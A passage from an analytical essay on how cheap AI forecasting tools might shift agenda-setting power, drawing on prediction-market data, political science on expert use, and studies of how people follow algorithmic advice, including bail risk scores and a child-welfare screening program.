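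Prediction markets in 2026 mostly cover questions that attract gamblers. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion of trading on that year's US elections. People had already traded about $3 billion on the 2028 elections. Trading on the two exchanges doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). In one week that September, traders exchanged about seven times as much as they had on all the 2026 elections, and Kalshi handled 80.5% of it (ReadWrite, 2026, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*). If people used such a market as their common reference for forecasts, it would have one main owner, which could decide which questions to list and how to settle them.

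Cheap AI labour would ease part of this problem by making small markets worth trading in. Alexander would like to see business move to Manifold, a play-money site where users write their own questions, but he expects Kalshi and Polymarket to stay dominant. Schwarz would ask AIs for forecasts directly. He argues that a market full of AIs is an inefficient way to get a forecast, because an AI will research a question on request, without the prospect of profit that people need. A town could then get an answer about its bus lane without attracting any traders. But dropping the bets would also remove the market's check on which AI forecasts best, since nobody could see which one wins money from the others.

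### Public forecasts and checks on power

A forecast that only its buyer sees does little for anyone else. Schwarz credits his co-founder Lawrence Phillips with the idea of building, as a public good, a large set of forecasts that feed into one another and stay consistent. A minister committed to a plan is unlikely to ask a private tool whether the plan will fail, but would find it hard to avoid a published figure that opponents and reporters keep quoting. Published figures also reach people who never use a forecasting tool, because ordinary chatbots can find them when they search the web. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that when many people see similar analyses, it becomes harder to manipulate the story or exploit what others don't know.

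Somebody has to pay for forecasts that everyone can read for free. If a foundation pays, it can shape the agenda by leaving questions out, and checking the accuracy of the published forecasts would not reveal this. Publishing the code and the rules for choosing questions would make the gaps easier to see.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wants to spread these tools because she worries that a small group could use a vast AI workforce to take control of important decisions. Courts, elections and legislatures evolved to work at human speed, and she fears they might not stop it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she proposes public AI tools for forecasting and fact-checking that courts and civil society can use. She also wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems, so that the executive is not the only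 one with them. A legislature could then test a president's claim that delay would be disastrous before giving up any power, much as some parliaments already use independent budget offices to check the government's figures.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests sharing the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. She favours tools that help people understand events because they would be useful whether the danger came from a coup, extreme wealth or public confusion. But she accepts that a tool that helps citizens coordinate would also help plotters.

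### Challenging an official forecast

Suppose Chicago's transport department brings the council the four options for charging drivers from FutureSearch's manual, with a forecast that a $9 charge would cut traffic by 12.5%. An alderman suspects that more buses would do better.

She starts by writing down which vehicles, streets and hours the department's forecast covers, the date it applies to, and what it is compared with. If the department's papers leave any of this out, she can ask about it in committee. She then asks a forecasting tool the same question twice, with and without the department's report attached. If the answer is 12% with the report and 6% without it, the forecast depends heavily on the department's evidence, and she can compare the two lists of sources to see what the department left out.

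Next she adds buses every five minutes to the options, with and without the $9 charge, and asks about the travel costs of low-paid workers as well as traffic. The council now has a forecast for an option the department never offered.

She checks the most important facts by hand, since the tool may be wrong about, for example, how many buses the city owns. She also repeats the exercise with another company's tool, though the two may share some mistakes. Six options, two outcomes, two tools and three runs of each make 72 forecasts, which would cost $576 even at $8 each, the price of the forecast about colds. She publishes all the results, including those she dislikes, along with a forecast that can soon be checked, such as traffic in the first month of a trial. The department can still ignore her, but the public would be able to see that it had.

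A small opposition party could do the same with the growth forecast behind a government's budget, and a journalist could do it with a ministry's claim about what will happen without a new law.

### Access without control

An alderman who runs her own forecast still depends on choices the vendor made out of her sight. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented story set in 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's economic models, which depend on one company's technology, predict that if the merger is blocked, China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse. The proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, because the same two companies made most of the advisers.

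That story depends on a near-monopoly in forecasting, which does not exist yet. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that little protects the start-ups from imitation, and he expects the big AI companies to copy them. Schwarz says that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about the present, which users can check. The alderman also needs less control over the forecasting tool than a donor does. A three-point slant in a vendor's forecasts could lead a foundation with a 10% cutoff to reject Intercept, but it would not remove buses from a list that the alderman wrote herself.

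People may not know what to put on the list, however. When Schwarz showed an early forecaster to dozens of consumers and managers, he was shocked at how they struggled to think of what to forecast, although they made decisions all day. The tool was not very accurate then, which may explain some of their trouble. But *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by a professional forecaster, argues that faster, more accurate and more plentiful forecasts will not by themselves be useful to decision-makers. Forethought proposes tools that turn a vague question into several precise ones and suggest related questions. These tools would help people who have no analysts, but they would also give the vendor much of the control over which questions get asked. Alexander's suggested prompt for ordinary chatbots leaves users more control, because it tells the chatbot to check any rewritten question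 with them before answering.

Harford compares pressing a button for a forecast to having an AI write an essay, because the person misses the thinking however good the result. An alderman who typed a request may not be able to defend her forecast under questioning the way the analysts who built the department's traffic model can defend theirs. She can read the sources, though that takes up some of the time she saved. She is still better off than when she had neither a forecast nor the sources.

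### What more money buys

Forethought expects the main users of such tools to be governments, companies and other organisations, with the public benefiting mostly through them. It also warns that the rich could get richer if more computing power keeps improving foresight. There is some evidence that spending helps. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that bots using more research services scored higher in an autumn 2025 tournament, with a correlation of 0.42. That would account for about 18% of the variation in scores (0.42 squared), and some of it may only reflect keen builders putting more effort into every part of their bots. Schwarz says that spending more on broad research questions began to produce better answers only in early 2026, so the advantage of a large budget may be growing.

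Money can also buy speed. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge, within 300 seconds of a breaking story, whether the news would unsettle the price of Bitcoin. A five-minute lead matters little when a council takes months to decide on a road charge, but a lead of several months matters much more. A lobbyist who sees early that the city will run short of transport money can suggest options to officials before the alderman knows about the shortfall.

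Wealthy users can also ask many questions and keep most of the answers private. Suppose a group that opposes the charge tries 20 reasonable wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of producing an alarming figure. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The group publishes that one and withholds the other 19. But the alderman can rerun the published question along with ten close variants, for $88 at most, and show that nearly all of them give less alarming answers. She needs the exact wording to do this, so requiring anyone who submits a forecast to the council to include the wording might help her more than a cheaper tool would.

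No such rule would cover forecasts that a group never submits. A bus manufacturer might learn privately that a safety inquiry would probably go against it, and work to make sure that nobody proposes one. A public forecast would warn everyone else, but only if somebody commissioned it.

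## The view that politics, not forecasts, sets the agenda

The alderman could publish all 72 of her forecasts and still get no buses, because the mayor had promised voters more parking. On a third view, most forecasts have as little effect. Decision-makers take up problems and options for political reasons, ignore the forecasts that conflict with their plans and quote the ones that help. If so, whoever controls a forecasting tool gains little power from it, and making the tool cheap spreads little power. The research behind this view mostly concerns human experts, and much of it predates language models.

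### Experts as ammunition

Christina Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, has studied why governments pay for research. From her work on immigration policy in Europe, she argues that officials are just as likely to have one of two other motives as to want better policy. They may want research that lends authority to a position they already hold, which she calls its substantiating function. Or they may want to show that their organisation is competent to decide, whatever the research finds.

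Boswell (2020) saw similar motives during the first weeks of Britain's COVID-19 lockdown. In *The return of the expert*, she describes how the government wanted the public to see that its decisions rested on science, while people on different sides of the debate used scientific claims to support their positions. Ministers also seemed to treat expert advice as insurance, because they could blame the scientists if the epidemic got out of hand.

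A forecasting tool would suit these purposes at least as well as a scientist, because it can't resign or call a newspaper when a minister misquotes it, as a human adviser can. In his July 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicts that defence analysts' slides will include a line saying that AI forecasters rate their new fighter jet more likely to prove useful than a competing design. The analysts in his example chose their jet before consulting the tool, so the forecast helps them sell an option already on the agenda.

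In Boswell's cases, the people with power choose which experts everyone else hears, whereas Véliz thinks that people who make forecasts gain power over those who hear them. An official who commissions a forecast controls it, but her influence over the agenda comes from her office. The forecast only makes her look better informed and earns the vendor a fee.

This argument assumes that officials can choose among several trusted forecasts, since a forecast helps them persuade people only if those people trust its source. If the public trusts just one tool, and that tool keeps giving a minister's favourite project a 7% chance of success, she can't quote it in support, and her opponents will quote it against her. A vendor with no serious rivals could therefore still influence what officials are willing to propose.

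### Waiting for the right moment

Kingdon, whose interviews showed specialists narrowing the list of options, also asked why an idea can make no progress for years and then suddenly advance. He described three largely independent streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out policies. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. An idea is most likely to advance when all three meet, during brief periods he called policy windows.

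A forecast can help persuade people that they have a problem, but it can't remove a hostile committee chair. Even if a tool gave the clean-air law for schools and offices a 90% chance of halving colds, the law wouldn't pass while legislators were fighting over a budget. After a severe flu season, they might pass it even if the forecast were much weaker.

Kingdon's account of urban mass transit shows that advocates can keep the same proposal while changing its justification. Advocates of federal support first presented mass transit as a cure for congestion, then as a way to reduce pollution when the environmental movement grew, and then as a way to save fuel when energy became the main concern. With a forecasting tool, they would presumably have asked a new question each time and cited the answer in support of the same proposal.

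Kingdon did his interviews in Washington in the late 1970s. His findings on timing probably apply to AI better than his findings on specialists, because making forecasts easier to produce doesn't make elections come sooner or give legislatures more time.

### Why forecasts go unused

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the policy research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts about AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It concludes that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. American intelligence agencies, for instance, largely neglected the forecasts of their own analysts' prediction market. Sarma and colleagues think one reason is that forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

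The US–China treaty to slow down AI is a good example. Alexander's movement is campaigning for it, and the tools gave it a chance of about 1 to 2%. Suppose that the chance is 2% with the campaign and would be 0.5% without it, and that a treaty would be worth $10 billion. The campaign is then worth

(0.02 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $150 million.

A campaigner could fully believe a forecast that gives their cause a 2% chance of success and still not know whether to stop, because the forecast doesn't show whether the chance would be lower without the campaign. If it would still be 2%, the campaign is worth nothing.

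Sarma and colleagues add that a decision depends not only on forecasts but also on the decision-makers' values, the options they think feasible, their budgets and political constraints, and their tolerance for risk. A venture capitalist and a government official who accept the same forecast may therefore act differently. Véliz would object that forecasts may themselves influence which options people think feasible.

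The underuse finding also supports the politics view less than it first appears to, because officials may have ignored forecasts for a reason that can be fixed. RAND's researchers recommend conditional forecasts and advise senior officials to build them into planning, which rarely happens otherwise. They also prefer scenarios to precise probabilities. AI forecasting tools already offer conditional forecasts, one for each option. If officials ignored the old forecasts because they didn't help them choose, they may well use the new ones, and then whoever enters the list of options gains influence. Better forecasts won't help if officials ignored the old ones because they had already made up their minds.

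### A forecaster who set a forecast aside

Alexander is strongly sympathetic to forecasting, yet he set aside the tools' forecasts for the treaty. He admits in the Astral Codex Ten essay that this looks bad, because he had been complaining that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview." A minister with a manifesto to defend would presumably find it even easier to reject such forecasts.

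His reason was that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. By November 2026 he had more evidence. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. That summer, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. But a treaty depends on diplomacy as well as on AI, and the tools have a better record of forecasting diplomacy.

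So his decision could be sound judgement or the selective use of expertise that Boswell describes. It would be easier to tell if the tools had returned 40%. A movement that dismissed 2% as outside the tools' competence but then quoted 40% in its fundraising would be using forecasts as ammunition.

He is pessimistic about politicians. Governments already pursue many policies that no honest expert supports, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, so he doubts that one more expert would stop them. He also sees clever people on Twitter repeat claims that they could quickly disprove by asking a chatbot. But he hopes that if AI makes some very good calls over the next several years, people will gradually become more willing to defer to expertise again.

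The view that politics sets the agenda may fit elected officials, who answer to voters, better than donors who pride themselves on following the numbers. Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that are heavily involved in AI safety and its funding. If the tools became good at forecasting AI, he expects these communities could quickly use them in grantmaking and policy work. A foundation that drops every proposal below 10% is therefore a more realistic worry than a parliament that does the same.

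### A ceiling on accuracy

Politicians might find it harder to ignore a tool that was plainly better than every human adviser. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think the best people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance in the events themselves.

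The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

With a given body of evidence, a forecaster can reduce only the second term. For an event with a 30% chance, somebody who says 40% will score 0.22 on average and a perfect forecaster will score 0.21, which is a very small gain. But *p* is the best estimate that the evidence allows, so someone with better evidence can lower the first term too. An AI that reads 212 sources might therefore score below what looked like a fixed limit to people who read twenty.

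The results of 2026 mostly fit the prediction, though AI caught up quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares ever-improving AIs with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. That objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, where the professionals are still competing. Wilson reports that their lead over the ten best bots had shrunk to 1.25 points per question by spring 2026 and narrowed further in the summer, though the summer change was not statistically significant. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, now thinks they are close.

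In early summer, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI bot would win the season's Cup, and one did, Hindustan Times reported. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

The best evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy comes from questions that prediction markets also cover. ForecastBench supplies the market price with each of these questions, so a forecaster can match the market by copying it. The benchmark had tested 527 human and AI entrants by August 2026, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none had beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests. An AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. Both may have run into irreducible error. Alternatively, AI may have happened to be drawing level that summer and will pull ahead. Alexander expects to know within a year or two.

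Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They add that the next step after finding such a bottleneck is to ask whether trials could be faster. By the same reasoning, a city council that gets its forecast in five minutes may still need a year to act on it, but it could change its procedures.

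A limit on the accuracy of forecasting tools would only partly support the politics view. If the best tool is no better than a good human team, a minister can ignore it without looking foolish, and its owner has no special knowledge to withhold. But the school board that frightened voters into approving an $80 million budget needed only a forecast that the voters couldn't check, whether or not it was accurate.

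### Which options get costed

People who think that whoever controls the forecast controls the agenda can accept nearly all of this. They reply that even if a decision-maker ignores a forecast when she decides the main question, it may still determine what her staff measure, cost and brief her on.

Suppose the mayor of Chicago reads that a $9 charge would cut traffic by 12.5%, remembers her promise to drivers and shelves the idea. By then, her staff have costed the three charges in the department's forecast and installed traffic counters to check the forecast, but nobody has recorded how long low-paid workers spend travelling. Two years later the city runs short of money and the mayor needs a transport plan within a month. Her staff have plans ready for the three charges but not for more frequent buses. The city also has no data on low-paid workers' travel times to put into a forecasting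 tool.

Kingdon's own theory leaves room for forecasts to influence the agenda. Policy windows close quickly, so advocates need a finished proposal before one opens, and specialists do most of the work of finishing proposals. Even if politics determines when the city acts, the earlier forecast may determine which proposals it has ready.

RAND's researchers describe a forecast that directed work in this way without any minister. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and the industry began to plan around his observation. Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any firm that left the curve would fall behind. The forecast shaped the whole industry's research agenda but gave Moore himself much less power than that suggests, since he could not have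 changed the curve once his competitors had adopted it. A vendor, by contrast, can change its tool's settings at any time.

AI-written text can reach decision-makers in their briefings even if they never use a forecasting tool. Language models wrote most of the prose of the RAND review from the lead researcher's outlines, and the team then corrected invented citations and overconfident claims. The team saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, though it stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. The researchers still chose the subjects. An official who also asked a model for the outline would give up some of that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person required to approve every AI decision will often become a rubber stamp.

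### Telling the two views apart

Both views allow a mayor to ignore the forecast, so the evidence to decide between them would have to come from choices made before the final decision, such as which options staff estimate costs for, what data they collect and what they give briefings on. If politics sets the agenda, these choices should follow elections, crises and the known wishes of the people in charge, whichever forecast the staff saw. If forecasts set it, the choices should change with the forecast even when the final decisions don't.

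A department could test this by running a forecasting tool on 40 proposals and showing staff the forecasts for a random half before they choose which proposals to cost. Suppose ten proposals in each half score below 10%. If staff cost six of those ten in the half without forecasts and only three in the half with them, the forecasts have removed about three proposals before any politician looked at them. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so several departments would have to take part.

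Vendors may also run a version of this test by accident. When a company changes its tool's default instructions, many forecasts will move by a few points for reasons unrelated to politics. If a foundation then drops from its shortlists the proposals that the change pushed below its cutoff, public mood can't be the explanation. Researchers would need the old and new forecasts and a record of the proposals that staff dropped, which few organisations publish.

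Detecting selective use would also require every forecast that officials commissioned, including the ones they never mentioned. Suppose a ministry commissions ten forecasts and quotes only the five that favour its plan. It is using those five to argue for the plan, but its staff may also have read the other five and dropped a few proposals because of them.

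## How closely decision-makers follow an algorithm's forecast

Forecasts can influence an agenda only if people respond to them. Suppose a programme officer at a foundation thinks that Intercept, the project against the common cold, has a 20% chance of success, and then reads a tool's forecast of 7%. She might lower her estimate to 13%. She might leave Intercept off the list she sends to the trustees. Or she might accept the 7% even though she has just read about a promising trial that the tool missed.

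Among the ways of following a forecast, only dropping an option is agenda-setting in itself. Adjusting an estimate towards the forecast has the same effect if it puts a proposal below a cutoff. When people defer to a forecast against their own evidence, whoever controls the tool can more easily get away with slanting it, because the people best placed to correct it stay quiet. Most studies measure adjustment or deference, and hardly any involve people who run governments or foundations.

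### Moving towards a number

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people on a university course play the part of a city manager. In each round the players forecast a quantity, such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They then saw a recommended figure and could revise their own. The game attributed the advice to the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), to an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or to a human expert, though the researchers had fixed all the figures in advance. They then looked for the weight *w* that best fitted the revisions, assuming that

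final forecast = (1 − *w*) · first forecast + *w* · advice.

The weight players put on the advice was 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for both personal AI and the human expert. This ranking means little because the margins of error overlap heavily (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI). On a second measure, which averages how far each player moved, enterprise AI ranked lowest, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. On both measures, players moved a good part of the way towards the advice, and this made their forecasts more accurate.

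If the programme officer gave the forecast a weight of 0.55, her estimate would fall from 20% to about 13%, which is still above her foundation's cutoff of 10%. Only an officer who began between 10% and about 14% would drop Intercept because of the forecast. But if the foundation applies its cutoff directly to the tool's number, it will drop Intercept regardless of the officer's estimate.

People also revise their estimates more when the advice contradicts them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the source of a piece of information, here an AI.) After each answer, an AI assistant told participants whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 judgements,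 they moved towards the AI's answer by an average of 7 percentage points. Participants who already thought the AI's answer was more than about 62% likely to be right barely changed their estimates, while those who had been confident of the opposite changed theirs the most. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers told participants how accurate the AI was.

This finding is some evidence against the view that politics sets the agenda, because if that view were right, people with firm opinions should dismiss forecasts that contradict them. But the task was to estimate a stranger's age from a photograph, so the result may not apply to politicians who have made promises to voters.

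Most companies produce their sales forecasts with statistical software and then adjust them by hand, according to the literature review in Feddersen (2024), *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. Managers sometimes adjust a forecast because they have information that the software lacks, such as news of a coming supply shortage. They also do it to show that they have looked at the forecast, to please colleagues, or to serve their own department's interests. At one British pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments improved the forecasts on average, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse.

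That software extrapolates past sales, and managers may find it harder to overrule a language model that gives a page of reasons for its forecast. Feddersen also ran an experiment with real Walmart sales data. Participants made fewer harmful adjustments when they could see how the program had built its forecast from a trend, seasonal cycles and special events. Yet they were most satisfied with the version that showed none of these components, so vendors may feel little pressure from users to show how their tools produce forecasts.

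### A second opinion from another AI

In some rounds of the city manager game, players saw recommendations from both AIs at once. They gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.28 to personal AI. The two AIs' combined weight of 0.65 was the same as enterprise AI's weight when players saw it alone, so personal AI gained influence at the expense of enterprise AI, while players relied on themselves as much as before. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the rounds used different tasks in a fixed order.

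Suppose a Chicago alderman weighs forecasts as these students did, and thinks a $9 charge on drivers would cut traffic by 5%. After seeing the transport department's forecast of 12.5%, she would settle on 9.9%. If she also saw a forecast of 5% from her own AI assistant, she would settle on 7.8%, which would undo a little under half of the department's influence on her estimate.

The department could respond by exaggerating, but it would have to forecast a cut of 18.2% to bring her back to 9.9%. Liu and Sinchaisri prove that an adviser who can predict the personal AI's advice, and knows how people weigh it, can offset that advice completely if people always consult the AI. Predicting the advice may be easy, because the adviser can put the same question to the same tool. The adviser does worse when it can't tell who will consult the personal AI, because the same forecast then has to work on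 people with and without a second opinion. In the model, an alderman who sometimes checks the department's figures therefore constrains it more than one who always does. However, the model assumes that nobody becomes suspicious of an extreme forecast, and an alderman might well dismiss one of 18.2%.

Many players didn't get a second opinion when it took some effort. In ten rounds, they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Much of that drop came from people who tried and ran out of time, since attempts fell only from 54% to 42%. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained it. Cheap forecasts can spread power only if people look at them, and busy officials may need more encouragement to do so than students playing for marks.

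### Giving up a sure dollar

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that a prediction can make people give up an option. Its four preregistered studies, with 1,305 people, used a game based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

A player can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A holds $1. Before she chooses, an AI predicts what she will do, and the experimenters put $3 in Box B if it predicts that she will take only that box. If it predicts that she will take both, they leave Box B empty. She knows these rules but doesn't see the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in the boxes.

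One argument is that she should take both boxes, because she will leave with a dollar more whatever Box B holds. The other is that her choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability *p*, players who take only Box B receive 3*p* dollars on average, and players who take both receive 1 + 3(1 − *p*). By this reasoning, she should take only Box B if *p* is above two thirds. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right.

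In the first two studies, about 43% of players gave up a dollar by taking only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with about 18% when a random device had filled the box. The odds of giving up the dollar (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 3.39 times as high with the AI, with a margin of error from 2.45 to 4.70. No AI had actually made a prediction, and in the first study the program always put $3 in Box B. Chatting with an AI beforehand made no significant difference. Compared with taking both boxes every time, the players' choices would reduce their earnings by 11% if Box B were always full and by 43% if it were always empty.

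It is less clear why players left the dollar behind. Players in the second study expected the AI to be right about 62% of the time on average, which is too low to justify leaving the dollar on either argument. Those who left it and those who took it had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Some players seem to have misunderstood the game. One expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and so did the opposite, but Box B would have been empty if the AI had made that prediction.

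The third study used imaginary situations. In one, a job-seeker has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Another equally attractive firm then invites her to an interview. Accepting can't hurt her because the first company has already decided, but some participants declined. Across three such situations, people gave up the extra option 10.6% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when human experts had. So people may respond to predictions in general and not defer especially to AI.

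Bachrach and Baratz describe a professor who kept quiet at a faculty meeting because he expected to lose. Similarly, a small charity might not apply to a foundation that screens applicants with a forecasting tool, because it expects the tool to score it badly. The foundation's records would then show no rejection, so nobody could tell from them that the tool had any effect.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted that half of them would take only Box B and that the other half would take both boxes. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. But most of the rise came from the group whose Box B was always empty, and repeatedly finding it empty is an ordinary reason to start taking the sure dollar.

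These results carry over only partly to forecasting tools. The players thought about a hidden prediction of their own behaviour, whereas donors see a forecast about the world. The experimenters also gave every player both options and recorded the final choice, so the study can't show whether a prediction stops people from thinking of an option.

### Going against one's own evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, but that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

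In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how closely 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed advice from an AI. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds they could check the advice against a printed guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

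Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, and people who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to switch. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets switched almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether it was an AI. Vendors write such descriptions, which gives them some influence over how closely people follow a forecast.

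People may check a tool less as it improves. Earlier studies cited by Kahn and colleagues found more errors from insufficient checking when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, the better a tool does in tournaments, the less likely its users are to notice a wrong forecast.

Most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks that already have an answer, such as flying an aircraft or making a diagnosis. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in predictions about the future, such as sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Every forecaster gets some of these wrong, and people who see a program make a mistake often stop using it. Policy forecasts are also predictions about the future, though users won't see most of the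 mistakes for years.

People may also defer selectively. In experiments published in 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave members of the Dutch public a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants followed the prediction no more closely when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants who did a version of the experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over an algorithm that helped to accuse innocent families of benefit fraud had made officials more cautious. If selective adherence extends to policy, an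 unfavorable forecast would hurt an unpopular proposal more than a popular one.

### Judges who overruled the score

American courts were using statistical risk scores long before anyone used language models to forecast. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider them before setting bail. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, The Intercept (2020) reported, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who had studied the change, said, "Judges were going back to their prior ways."

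According to the American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac blamed politics for how little the scores reduced the number of people in jail in Kentucky and Virginia. Both states choose judges in ways that reward looking tough on crime.

Later studies describe similar resistance. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new score meant to guide sentencing. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. Esthappan adds that the scores may lend legitimacy to officials who make controversial decisions. The ministers Boswell describes used experts for much the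 same purpose.

Of the people in these studies, the judges come closest to being powerful officials, and they often did not follow the algorithm. But a risk score gives its controller little agenda-setting power even over a judge who always follows it, because every defendant still comes before the court. A judge who distrusts the score can look at the person and the file. Intercept's supporters get no chance to argue for it if the foundation's staff have already removed it from the list.

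### Families who never reached the list

Child-welfare hotlines work more like the foundation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county will investigate and which to screen out. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used past records to predict, among other things, whether a child would later be removed from home, and showed a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

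De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the change. The county still investigated about 45% of calls, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but the mix of calls changed. Workers screened in 71% of calls with a correctly calculated removal risk of 18 or more, up from 58%, and a smaller share of low-risk and moderate-risk calls. Although workers remained free to disagree with the score, it changed which families got a social worker's attention, which is agenda-setting power over individual cases.

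The county then discovered that the program had been misreading some records, often as zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores without knowing it. Their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the faulty ones on their screens. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They screened in 66% of all calls the program marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake.

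The workers clearly used information of their own, but the faulty scores may still have done harm. More than half of the families whom the program wrongly marked as mandatory were investigated, and nobody knows how many would have been with the correct score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did so well because they heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. Workers hired later might trust the score more. A programme officer with forty proposals can read them, but she often has no independent source on how likely a vaccine is to work. Her foundation may soon have staff who have never assessed a proposal without a forecast.

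*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews a wider range of studies and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. People, including experts, tend to defer to automated systems and scrutinise decisions less. When they depart from the algorithm's advice, they usually do so in the wrong cases, and American judges who depart from it mostly make outcomes worse. If this is the normal pattern, requiring a person to approve each decision gives weak protection against a slanted forecast. The hotline suggests that this requirement can work when the person has separate evidence and time to look at it.

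### People at the top

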